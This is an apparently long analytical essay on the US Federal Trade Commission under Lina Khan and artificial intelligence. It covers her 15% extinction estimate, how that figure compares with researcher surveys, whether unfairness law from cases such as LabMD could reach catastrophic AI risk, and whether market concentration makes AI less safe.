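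In the joint statement, Khan, Vestager and the other officials promised to scrutinize closely any claim that interoperability would require sacrifices to privacy or security. They had reason to be wary, since a dominant company can use security as an excuse to shut out competitors. But a frontier developer that restricted access to a dangerous model would also have to cite security, and the officials did not discuss how they would tell an honest claim from a pretext. They also wrote of acting before risks became "irreversible harms", but the risks they had listed were to competition, consumers and creators.

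Staff came closest to discussing AI safety in the 2025 report, when they described Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and a spokesperson said the two companies would keep meeting, partly to strengthen "collaboration across safety and security". Staff quoted this to show that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and did not examine the safety work. The FTC did not ask about safety testing in its 6(b) orders either. It did ask about decisions to launch or discontinue products, so the answers could have included a partner's objection to releasing a risky model, but the published report describes no such case.

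Staff and the four officials also did not consider competing developers working together on safety. The joint statement warns that competitors could use algorithms to fix prices or exchange sensitive information. In the report, staff cited existing FTC guidance that a partnership can be preferable to a merger but that some agreements, including ones between competitors, break the law. Staff regarded model development methods, chip plans and customer data as sensitive. This suggests that two developers comparing the results of dangerous-capability tests would face less legal risk if they left those details out, but that is an inference, since nobody at the agency addressed the case.

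One commissioner mentioned commitments that some AI companies had made to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI, but she saw them as a possible threat to free speech. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between companies were carrying out such terms in ways that restricted what people could say. Khan argued elsewhere that concentration is itself unsafe, but staff did not make that argument in either the post or the report.

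### The forecast and the market of 2026

By late 2026 the forecast of concentration had partly come true. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). All three companies had received 6(b) orders. But Anthropic and OpenAI were young companies that had caught up with incumbents while depending on them for money and chips, so the market for the best models was more open to newcomers than staff had feared.

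The cost of computing has grown much as FTC staff expected. When staff wrote their report, Anthropic's publicly reported commitments to Amazon and Google came to at least $7 billion. It later had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Very few newcomers could raise money on that scale.

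Low-cost Chinese open-weight models have made the market below the frontier more competitive. In a report covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees said American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. One of their examples was the delivery company DoorDash, which FTC staff had cited less than two years earlier as a customer using AI models through Amazon's cloud. FTC staff had said in 2023 that open models could change the outcome of competition in generative AI, and they have done so for many ordinary uses.

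Open models weaken control over models more than control over computing power, because a company that downloads one still needs chips to run it and may rent them from the same cloud providers. Developers of open models could also stop releasing new versions, a pattern called "open first, closed later". The House chairs called the reliance on Chinese models a security risk and wanted to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would remove some of this competition on safety grounds.

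### Which posts the FTC removed

In 2025, after Ferguson took over, the FTC removed at least three AI posts by Khan's staff from its website. One was "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", from July 2024, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* named two others, "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" and "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI", and reported that the administration gave no explanation.

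The agency removed only some of its material from the period. The June 2023 post on competition was apparently still online in April 2026, and in July so was the staff post about the AI partnerships. In August the FTC still listed both partial dissents in its index of public statements. One sentence from the open-weights post also survives as a quotation in the staff's January 2025 report.

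## What did Lina Khan say about the chance that AI kills everyone?

Khan gave her 15% estimate on *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast hosted by the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. The episode, The New York Times' *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023), came out on November 10, 2023, eight days after her talk at Stanford. According to the show notes, she came on to discuss the FTC's approach to AI and whether her tactics against big technology companies were working.

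### The two exchanges

Catastrophic risk came up twice in the interview. Early on, the hosts asked about the worst cases, in which someone uses AI to make a bioweapon or AI systems take over. Khan said she was grateful that it was "not my job to think about that level of risk". She then discussed harms that her job did cover: scammers who clone a person's voice, automated discrimination and the loss of privacy.

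Her description of the government's division of labor was fairly accurate. Biden's executive order, then eleven days old, had left AI and weapons to other departments. The FTC had plenty of present harm to deal with. The next month it announced a settlement barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. In *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future* (Hendrix, 2024), Bedoya said Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged an 11-year-old girl as a possible shoplifter, and she was stopped and searched.

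At the end of the interview the hosts asked for Khan's p(doom), which they put as the chance that AI will "kill us all". She said she leaned toward lower risk. They asked whether she was at zero. "No, not zero," she answered. "Maybe like 15%." The tone was light, and she called her answer optimistic. (These quotations follow a machine-made transcript, so a small word may be wrong.)

The two answers are compatible, since an official can believe a danger is real and still be glad that preventing it is someone else's job. Khan's first answer was about the limits of her own job, which she knew very well, while her second was a guess about something outside it. She said much more in the same interview about closed AI systems and the responsibility of companies upstream.

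### No time span and no reasons

A useful probability estimate specifies a clearly defined event, the period in which it might happen, and any conditions the estimate assumes, but Khan's hosts specified only the event when they asked her for one.

The question Khan was asked covered only outcomes in which everyone dies. Many people who give a p(doom) have something broader in mind. In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI would cause mass death or extinction. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom), depending on what is meant by doom. If Khan took the question literally, her 15% should be compared with his 20%.

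It matters even more that Khan didn't say what period her estimate covered. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance of extinction over ten years would mean about 1.6% a year, which would be an emergency for whoever was in office. Over a hundred years, it would mean about 0.16% a year, which would leave time for several generations of officials to work on it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Though 10% is lower than Khan's 15%, his estimate may well be more alarming because it covers only a decade.

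Some estimates also assume that a certain kind of AI gets built. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that it kills everyone if they do, and no danger otherwise. That person's p(doom) is 30% assuming superintelligence is built and 15% without that assumption. Nobody asked Khan which she meant, and nothing suggests she had the distinction in mind.

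She also gave no reasons for her figure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the risk at about 20% in July 2023, had explained his. He based it partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a better than even chance that, once it did, AI itself or the people using it would turn it against humanity on a large scale. A critic can dispute either of those inputs, but only the total in Khan's case. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts forecasters by whether they think outside control of AI can work, instead of by their numbers alone. That is a sensible way to compare them, but Khan didn't say enough to be placed in a group.

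### Why 15%?

Khan may have meant what she said. The hosts' last question was only whether she was at zero, so a plain "no" would have been enough, but she volunteered a number. Her estimate was ordinary for someone who had been following the debate, and a little below Bengio's. It was also awkward for the head of a federal agency, because people could ask what she was doing about the risk, so she had safer answers available if she only wanted to be agreeable.

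However, the estimate is hard to find in her prepared speeches. Someone who had carefully concluded that there was roughly a one-in-seven chance of everyone dying would probably mention it somewhere. Khan opened the FTC's Tech Summit on AI eleven weeks after the podcast. In the transcript published by the FTC (2024), she acknowledged that the new tools had inspired "apprehension, and fear" along with awe and wonder. The dangers she then named were fraud, discrimination, surveillance and control by a handful of dominant firms. She finished by saying that much about the technology's future was uncertain but that "we have the experience and expertise to meet the moment". Her view that such risks were not her job could partly explain why she didn't mention extinction, but it doesn't explain this confidence, which is strange if she had extinction in mind.

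Another possibility is that she gave an answer that suited the occasion. By late 2023 p(doom) was a familiar question in technology circles, and some critics of the term think that giving a number mostly signals that the speaker belongs to the group that takes AI risk seriously. On a show like *Hard Fork*, an answer of zero might have seemed naive, and 60% would have needed a lot of explanation. Roose has put his own estimate at 5–15% and Newton has put his at 5%, so Khan's answer was at the high end of what her hosts would find normal. The light tone and the placement of the question at the very end also fit this reading. But it explains why she gave a number better than it explains her choice of number, since 5% would have suited the occasion just as well.

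Alternatively, she may have been hedging. She first leaned toward lower risk without naming a figure, and gave one only when the hosts pressed her. "Maybe like 15%" could be a polite way of saying that she thought the disaster unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Axios explained that people in AI labs can likewise use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. This reading best explains why she called her answer optimistic. A literal 15% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 1.2 billion lives, which is optimistic only compared with forecasts of 50% or more.

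The most likely explanation combines all of these. Khan thought the risk was above zero, and she picked the number on the spot in a setting where people expected one. If so, the words "not zero" are good evidence of what she believed, but the figure is weak evidence. She could as easily have said 10% or 20%, so her podcast answer can't support an argument that depends on the difference.

### How 15% compares with researchers' estimates

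AI researchers disagree widely on this question. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Khan's estimate of 15% was close to the mean and three times the median.

Both statements are true because a few very high answers raise the mean but barely change the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 70%. Their mean is 14.4%, as in the real survey, and their median is 5%. Without the 70% answer, the mean would fall to about 8% and the median would still be 5%. The person who said 15% is close to the mean but more worried than seven of the other nine.

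The median is a better guide than the mean to whether Khan's view was typical, and by that measure she was more worried than most researchers. The mean is more useful for pooling everyone's opinions if one thinks the most worried people may know something the rest have missed. Her closeness to the mean was probably a coincidence, because the press did not cover the results until January 2024.

Taken literally, Khan's 15% is more pessimistic relative to the researchers' average of 14.4% than the numbers suggest, because her question covered only death, while theirs also included permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The researchers' median answer in 2023 also ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the survey worded the question, according to a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

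People close to the field of AI safety tend to give much higher estimates than Khan's. In one small survey of that community, about 60 people estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34.1%, and nine of them put the chance at 70% or more. Respondents chose to take part, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to do so, so these figures should not be taken to represent the views of AI researchers in general. Still, Khan was right to call herself an optimist by the standards of this group.

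Her answer is evidence about Khan and about how normal it had become by 2023 for a senior official to talk this way, but it is not evidence about AI. She is a lawyer who was answering a question outside her field, and a forecaster who already had the surveys would learn nothing about the risk by adding her figure to them.

### How the number traveled

The show notes for the episode did not mention the estimate, which was preserved mainly in lists of such numbers. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* included Khan as "head of FTC", alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. PauseAI warned that people on the list were using different definitions and that many had given no time span.

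A list like this makes Khan's answer look more official than it was, because it gives her job title and omits her remark, earlier in the same interview, that this level of risk was not her job.

It is unclear whether Khan has since explained or revised the figure. In a later version of its list, PauseAI noted that Hinton had moved from 10% to "kinda 50-50" on whether things would turn out well for humanity, but Khan's entry still had no note.

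Her answer also came well before most of the public had heard of p(doom). That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 110 million times. Hubinger gave his estimate in support of Coxon. Axios reported that millions of people were shocked to learn that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. It compared the news to hearing Boeing's head of safety say that the company's next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The article cited Hinton, Musk and Amodei to show that Hubinger was not unusual. It did not mention Khan, who had given a similar number while running a federal agency.

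### What the rest of the Commission said

None of the FTC's main texts on AI from 2023 to January 2025 discusses human extinction or the loss of human control over AI. Khan's prepared remarks at the roundtable, at Stanford and at the Tech Summit do not discuss these risks either.

Khan's colleague Bedoya, one of the three Democrats who made up the whole Commission for most of 2023, was less worried than she was. "I do not see the existential threats to our society that others do," he told a conference of privacy professionals, in a passage that Fox News quoted. He spoke seven months before Khan gave her 15% estimate, on April 5, 2023 (Grande, 2023, *AI May Be New But It's Not Unregulated, FTC's Bedoya Says*). The law firm Perkins Coie (2023) included the remark in the first of its ten takeaways for businesses from the conference.

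Bedoya's phrase is vaguer than the question Khan answered, because a threat to "our society" might not threaten everyone's life. He also said "personally", so, like Khan, he was not speaking for the agency. But his remark is a good reason not to treat her number as the view of the FTC, or even of its Democrats.

The following February, he told Hendrix that his real worry was consequential decision-making that people cannot see. He described the case of Gary Bent, a physicist recovering from cancer surgery whose insurer refused to pay for the rehabilitation his surgeon had prescribed. Senator Richard Blumenthal alleged that an algorithm had recommended the refusal.

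But Bedoya did not dismiss the people who were frightened. He noted that some developers called their own systems "a little bit scary", partly because the models picked up skills nobody had intended to teach them. In April, he asked his audience to imagine Apple launching the iPhone to 100 million people without knowing what it could do or why, "all while claiming to be frightened of it". He believed consumer protection authorities had never dealt with anything like a product whose makers feared it and understood it so little. He also warned that a product's unpredictability was rarely a legal defense for the company that made it.

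## Could the FTC have used its consumer protection power against a catastrophic risk?

If a company released a model that it had reason to fear, the FTC's most natural charge would have been unfairness, because a developer that discloses a danger has deceived nobody, even if it releases the product anyway. Under the U.S. Code, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress added this test to the FTC Act in 1994, taking it largely from a policy statement the agency sent to two senators in 1980.

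### The test applied to a dangerous model

Suppose a developer releases a model, and there is a small chance that someone will use it to make a biological weapon and kill a great many people.

Death is clearly a substantial injury, and the FTC's 1980 statement listed "unwarranted health and safety risks" among the harms that could make a practice unfair. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court held that a company whose poor security made an attack foreseeable is not protected by the mere fact that hackers did the direct damage. The same reasoning could apply if an AI developer objected that someone else would do the killing.

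People would also be unable to avoid the injury, because choosing a different chatbot, or never having used the model at all, would not protect them from a pandemic. The Commission took a similar view in 2016, when it ruled against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory that had exposed patients' records. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Commission reasoned that most of those patients did not know LabMD had their data.

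Weighing the benefits is harder, since a good model may help millions of people. If all those benefits counted in the developer's favor, the FTC might well lose. But the Commission can define the practice more narrowly, as releasing the model without a particular safeguard. Then only the benefits of leaving out the safeguard count, and those are mostly savings of time and money. The FTC did something like this in LabMD, where it relied on evidence that the laboratory could have fixed its security cheaply. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate. An unfairness case would therefore be much easier to win if the developer had skipped a cheap test than if the FTC were demanding a year's delay.

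All of this assumes that the injury is "likely", and the FTC and a federal court have disagreed about what that word means.

### How likely is "likely"?

The LabMD case began in 2005, when a billing manager installed a music-sharing program called LimeWire on her work computer. The program let strangers download a file containing the personal details of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a data security company, found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and arranged for the FTC to get a copy after LabMD refused. There was no evidence that any patient had suffered identity theft. In 2015 the FTC's administrative law judge dismissed the case because the agency had not shown that injury had occurred or was likely.

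The Commission, then under Edith Ramirez, reversed that decision 3–0 in July 2016. It held that the disclosure of medical information was itself an injury and, as a separate ground, that the exposure was likely to cause further injury. It interpreted "likely" to require only a "significant risk", not a probable injury, and judged that risk by combining the probability of an injury with its size. A practice could therefore be unfair "even if the likelihood of the injury occurring is low", provided the potential injury was large.

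That is the best support in the FTC's own decisions for acting against a catastrophic risk. But the Commission did not need it to rule against LabMD because, according to the FTC's press release, it found that the likelihood and the size of the harm were both high.

According to the law firm WilmerHale, the FTC cited its 1984 case against International Harvester to show that failing to warn of a risk below 0.001% could be unfair if the result might be death or disfigurement. The company's tractors could spray hot fuel over the driver when someone opened the fuel tank. The risk was tiny for each tractor, but harm was close to certain across all the tractors in use, and fuel fires had already injured and killed people. In its decision, the FTC (1984) also noted that unfairness cases usually involve "actual and completed harms", though they could be based on likely harm.

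LabMD appealed, and in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016) the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order while it considered the case. The judges had consulted the same dictionaries as the Commission but interpreted "likely" differently. They accepted that the word need not mean highly probable, but did not think it could reasonably cover "something that has a low likelihood".

This ruling was preliminary, and the court never settled the point. In the final decision, *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly and threw out the order on other grounds. Still, the doubts are a bad sign for the FTC, because the judges expressed them even though courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, so a court today would have more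 freedom to disagree.

### Where the two readings part

Suppose three companies each sell a product with a hidden danger. The figures are invented.

| Product | Danger | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater used by 10 million people | Each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| Boiler in a single building | 60% chance of an explosion that kills 10 people | 6 | 60% |
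| AI model | 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 1 million people | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The heater and the boiler are "likely" to kill in the ordinary sense of the word, but the AI model is not. By expected deaths, the model is as dangerous as the heater and more than 160 times as dangerous as the boiler. An agency bound by the ordinary meaning could therefore act against the boiler but not against the model. International Harvester's tractors were like the heater, so that case offers little guidance on the model.

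Suppose that a $5 million test would halve the risk from the AI model. On average it would save 500 lives, at $10,000 each, and almost nobody would say that the developer's savings from skipping it outweighed the harm. But the Commission must also show that the injury is likely, and on the court's reading a 0.1% chance would not be enough.

The Commission's reading also has a serious problem, because it sets no obvious minimum probability of harm. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, more than in the boiler example. Almost any powerful technology could fail such a test if someone gave a frightening enough estimate, and in LabMD the Commission said it did not need "precise quantification".

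In its 1980 statement, the FTC ruled out "merely speculative harms", but a footnote allowed for "a significant risk of concrete harm". A danger that had shown up in the developer's own tests would meet that standard much more easily than a general forecast. Khan's 15% would be of little use in court because it was an estimate about AI as a whole, not any particular release. Even if a judge accepted the number, 15% is well short of "probable".

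### What the FTC did with its powers

The AI cases of Khan's term dealt with more familiar harms. In May 2023 the government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and of failing to delete them when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. In a statement that Khan and Slaughter joined, Bedoya wrote that a company's wish to improve its algorithms did not override legal limits on how long it could keep data. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, which it accused of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

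The principle in the Alexa case could apply beyond privacy, because a frontier developer might also say that technical progress required it to take a risk. But in Amazon's case, a children's privacy rule already limited how long the company could keep the recordings. The FTC had no similar limit on dangerous capabilities to enforce.

The facial recognition case against Rite Aid came closer to a charge of inadequate safety testing. The FTC alleged unfairness partly because the chain had not checked the system's accuracy before putting it in stores. The agency could point to thousands of false matches and to customers staff had wrongly confronted, so it did not have to rely on a small probability of harm.

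The FTC's demand for information from OpenAI, which became public in July 2023, was broader. The agency asked about data security and false statements about real people, and also about how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a model. The FTC brought no public charge against the company before Khan left, but the demand shows that the agency could make a developer explain its safety testing without first proving a violation. That may have been its most useful power against catastrophic risk, though judging answers about biological weapons would have taken expertise that Biden's order sought in other departments.

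In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Four were conventional deception cases and drew no dissent. One of these was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The other three were against businesses that had promised customers easy income from online stores, supposedly with the help of AI.

Deception law could still be useful against a catastrophic risk. If a developer promised to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped the test, the FTC would only have to show that the promise was misleading and mattered to customers, not that a disaster was likely. But a developer can avoid such a case by promising less, and silence about a small risk usually wouldn't be deceptive. In the International Harvester decision, the FTC reasoned that a seller implies that its product is free of "gross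 safety hazards", but not necessarily of "relatively improbable dangers".

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the Commission referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Ferguson objected. As in the Rytr case, part of Operation AI Comply, the commissioners disagreed sharply when the agency went beyond false advertising.

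### Rytr and the pencil makers

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that wrote customer reviews. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had used the feature to produce hundreds or even thousands of reviews. It charged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and that offering the feature was itself unfair because the feature had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews.

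Ferguson and Holyoak dissented when the Commission announced the case, and again when it made the order final in December 2024. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers, since someone could use any of these to create a false advertisement. The dissenters also pointed out that the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review.

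The agency adopted their view a year later. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The White House also told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Commission set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson, by then chair, and Mark Meador concluded that the agency had not shown any likely substantial injury in its original complaint. They also thought the agency had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence, since a customer could use it to write an honest first draft.

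The dissenters had the better argument on the facts of Rytr. The possible harm was modest and the evidence for it was thin, so even the Commission's reasoning in LabMD would not have helped much. A model that could help someone build a weapon is different because the harm could be enormous and the developer, unlike a pencil maker, may have found the danger in its own tests.

The 2025 order also still allows some cases against suppliers. The FTC accepted that a company can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to violate Section 5. That theory applies to a tool for scammers but not to a weapon. A terrorist attack is not a deceptive trade practice, so the FTC would have to rely on unfairness and prove that the injury was likely.

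### Staff advice on foreseeable misuse

In three blog posts in early 2023, FTC staff told companies to think about such dangers before selling a product. In February they wrote that a company should know the foreseeable risks of its AI product before putting it on the market, and could not excuse itself by calling the technology a black box it did not know how to test.

The March post, on chatbots, deepfakes and voice clones, was the most demanding. Staff told developers to consider, from the design stage onward, how people might misuse a product, and to ask whether the risk was too high to offer it. Staff said developers that went ahead should take reasonable precautions before release and build in safeguards that others could not easily remove, because warning customers against misuse was not enough. In May, staff added that companies building AI might regret laying off their ethics teams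 if the FTC later asked how they had assessed risks.

A developer that followed this advice would in practice have to test for dangerous uses and be willing to withhold a product. It would also have trouble releasing an open-weights model, since users can strip out the safeguards. FTC staff elsewhere welcomed open models as a source of competition, and these posts did not resolve that tension.

The advice fell well short of requiring safety tests. Staff wrote mainly about fraud, impersonation and manipulation, and did not name any tests, set an acceptable level of risk or require anyone to report results. A developer that ignored the posts would break the law only if its conduct was itself unfair or deceptive. In effect, each company had to decide how careful to be and might not learn for years whether the FTC agreed.

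In February 2024, the Commission proposed turning some of this advice into law. Its proposed rule prohibited supplying a product, including an AI tool, to people the supplier knew or had reason to know were using it for impersonation scams. The Commission had not finished the rule when Khan left.

### What the FTC could have ordered

The FTC's most distinctive remedy in AI cases is model deletion, which requires a company to destroy models it built with improperly obtained data. The agency used it against the photo app Everalbum before Khan arrived, and against WW (formerly Weight Watchers), Ring and Rite Aid during her term. Deletion can hurt more than a fine because the company loses what it gained from the violation. But the FTC ordered deletion in these cases because of how the companies had collected or used people's data, not because of what the models could help someone do. Deletion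 would also achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded a model's weights.

A softer order, requiring a developer to run a good safety program, might not be enforceable. In 2018 the court threw out the Commission's order that LabMD maintain a "reasonably designed" security program. Tjoflat imagined a hearing at which the FTC's expert testified that such a program had to include some measure "x" and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagreed. The judge would have no way to tell from the order who was right. An order to conduct "reasonable" testing for catastrophic risk would have the same defect, and experts disagree even more about such testing than about data security.

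According to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), most of the FTC's existing data-security orders contained similar requirements. To be safe, the FTC would have to name the test and the result that should stop a release. Such an order would be clear but could soon become outdated.

The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and most leading AI developers are in California. But under the U.S. Code, a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it used the practice in question. A developer with users in Florida could therefore appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, which had already ruled against the agency.

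The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek a penalty if the company knowingly broke a specific rule, or if the company knew that the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a fully argued case against someone else. Settlements don't count for this purpose, and many of the FTC's AI cases ended in settlements. The FTC could obtain $25 million from Amazon over Alexa because the case involved the children's privacy rule.

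At the time of the 2018 ruling, the maximum penalty for violating an FTC order was $41,484 per violation, or per day of a continuing violation. At that rate, a violation lasting a hundred days would cost about $4.1 million, which is very little for a company that spends $1 billion training a model. The total can be far higher if there are many separate violations. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order.

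The process is also slow. The FTC began investigating LabMD in 2010, filed its complaint in 2013 and lost in court in 2018, four years after the laboratory closed. Only a court injunction could stop a dangerous model before its release. To get one, the FTC would need to know about the danger in time and persuade a judge that the release would be unlawful.

### Would this stretch the statute?

Before the Commission ruled on LabMD, Berin Szóka of TechFreedom argued that if a "significant risk" was enough, the FTC would no longer have to prove any particular likelihood of injury, and the first requirement of the test would mean nothing. Any company that held customer data could then be in violation, since no security system is perfect, and the choice of whom to prosecute would be political. The objection is at least as strong for AI, because every highly capable model carries some risk of disaster.

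The FTC had also gotten into trouble in 1978, when it tried to use its unfairness power to ban all advertising aimed at children. In response, Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days, and restricted its power to make rules on the subject. The 1980 statement was partly an attempt to reassure Congress that the agency would concentrate on real injuries to consumers.

In LabMD, the Commission replied that Section 5 has a "prophylactic purpose" and that it judges the likelihood of harm at the time of the practice, regardless of what happened later, according to AGG's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases*. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the FTC must wait for victims, but it doesn't answer Szóka, because an agency that can act before any harm occurs may still have to show that the harm is probable.

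A better reply is that the phrase "significant risk" comes from the 1980 statement on which Congress based the test. The court's own reasoning also helps. Tjoflat wrote that a finding of unfairness must rest on a policy established in the Constitution, statutes or judge-made law, and he thought the source in LabMD was negligence law. Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 formula for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. A developer that skipped the $5 million test would be negligent under that formula.

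Even so, Congress used "likely" in the statute rather than "significant risk," which comes from a footnote to a letter Congress did not write. The critics have the stronger textual argument when the danger is a single improbable disaster. The FTC would have a better case if a developer's own evidence showed a substantial chance of serious harm, or if a smaller harm was bound to affect some of the model's many users.

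The FTC also has an old precedent for leaving such a danger to others. In the 1980 statement, it said it had denied a petition for a rule requiring fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans, because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons. By the same reasoning, the FTC would have deferred to the Commerce and Energy Departments in 2023, but Biden's order gave them no general power to block a release. Khan, who in 2026 called for using existing law against dangerous AI products, could have answered that deferring to those departments left the release decision to the developer.

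## Did Khan think concentration makes AI less safe?

If developers decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, it matters how many developers there are and how much pressure each is under. Khan distrusted markets run by a few large companies, partly because she thought they were fragile and hard for governments to control, and she applied some of this to AI. But in none of her main remarks on the subject did she say that concentration makes an AI catastrophe more likely. Getting from what she said to that conclusion takes five steps, and two of them are not hers:

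1. When many people depend on one supplier or one design, a single fault can hurt all of them. Khan said this about several industries, including AI.
2. A company with little competition has less reason to make its products good. Khan said this about Boeing.
3. AI developers with little competition would therefore take less care over safety. This is an inference.
4. Powerful incumbents can capture the government bodies that are meant to check them. Khan said this about AI companies, once in connection with safety testing.
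5. A concentrated AI industry is therefore more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is also an inference.

### One fault, many victims

In her *Hard Fork* interview in November 2023, Khan compared closed AI systems with open ones. She accepted that closed systems offer clearer checkpoints, where a developer can refuse a dangerous request, and that national security may justify keeping some systems closed. But she worried that closed systems create uniformity, which can make them easier to hack.

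She made similar points about other industries. In March 2024, she told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, that in a concentrated system "a single shock can have cascading effects", citing shortages of baby formula and IV bags, according to Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan*. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* quotes Khan as saying that such incidents "reveal how concentration can create fragile systems". Two years later, as a private citizen, she told Krugman that a government that relies entirely on an outside supplier can lose a service overnight because of "a single business decision".

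The CrowdStrike outage led airlines to cancel nearly 7,000 flights, and ProMarket reported one insurer's estimate that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion. But CrowdStrike was only a mid-sized company. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, blamed companies that sacrifice resilience for expediency, which a company in a competitive market may do as readily as a monopolist. The outage was so large because so many organizations used the same product. AI could have this problem even in a competitive market if hundreds of rival companies built their products on the same open model.

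Diversity also protects against some dangers much better than others. Suppose every hospital in a country uses the same AI model, which has a 10% chance of failing badly in any year. If the hospitals split equally among three models, each with an independent 10% risk, the chance that every hospital loses its system in the same year falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one model fails rises to about 27%. This helps the hospitals, since most of them can usually carry on. But it increases the danger when one failure is enough for a disaster, as when a terrorist needs only one model that will help with a weapon.

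Khan's examples were all like the hospitals. The other kind of danger grows with the number of developers, because each one adds a chance of an accident or misuse, and Khan favored policies that would bring in more developers. In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, a *New York Times* article published days after she left the FTC, Khan (2025) recalled arguing at the agency that developers should release enough information about their models for smaller companies to compete without depending on dominant ones.

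### Boeing as a warning

A "national champion" is a large company in a strategic industry that a government protects so it can compete abroad. In the Carnegie speech, Khan called Boeing the "single best example" of why this strategy can be catastrophic, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’* (2024). In 1997, Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners. Khan said Boeing then spent less on innovation and let quality slip, because companies with little competition have "limited incentive to improve their products". Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

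The think tank ITIF disputed almost all of this. Its *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"* (2024) points out that Boeing still had a formidable competitor in Europe's Airbus, whose share of the world market rose from 16% to a third in the decade to 1997 and has grown since. Boeing's quality thus declined while its competition was getting stronger. ITIF found it more plausible that the merger did harm by replacing an engineering culture with a cost-cutting one.

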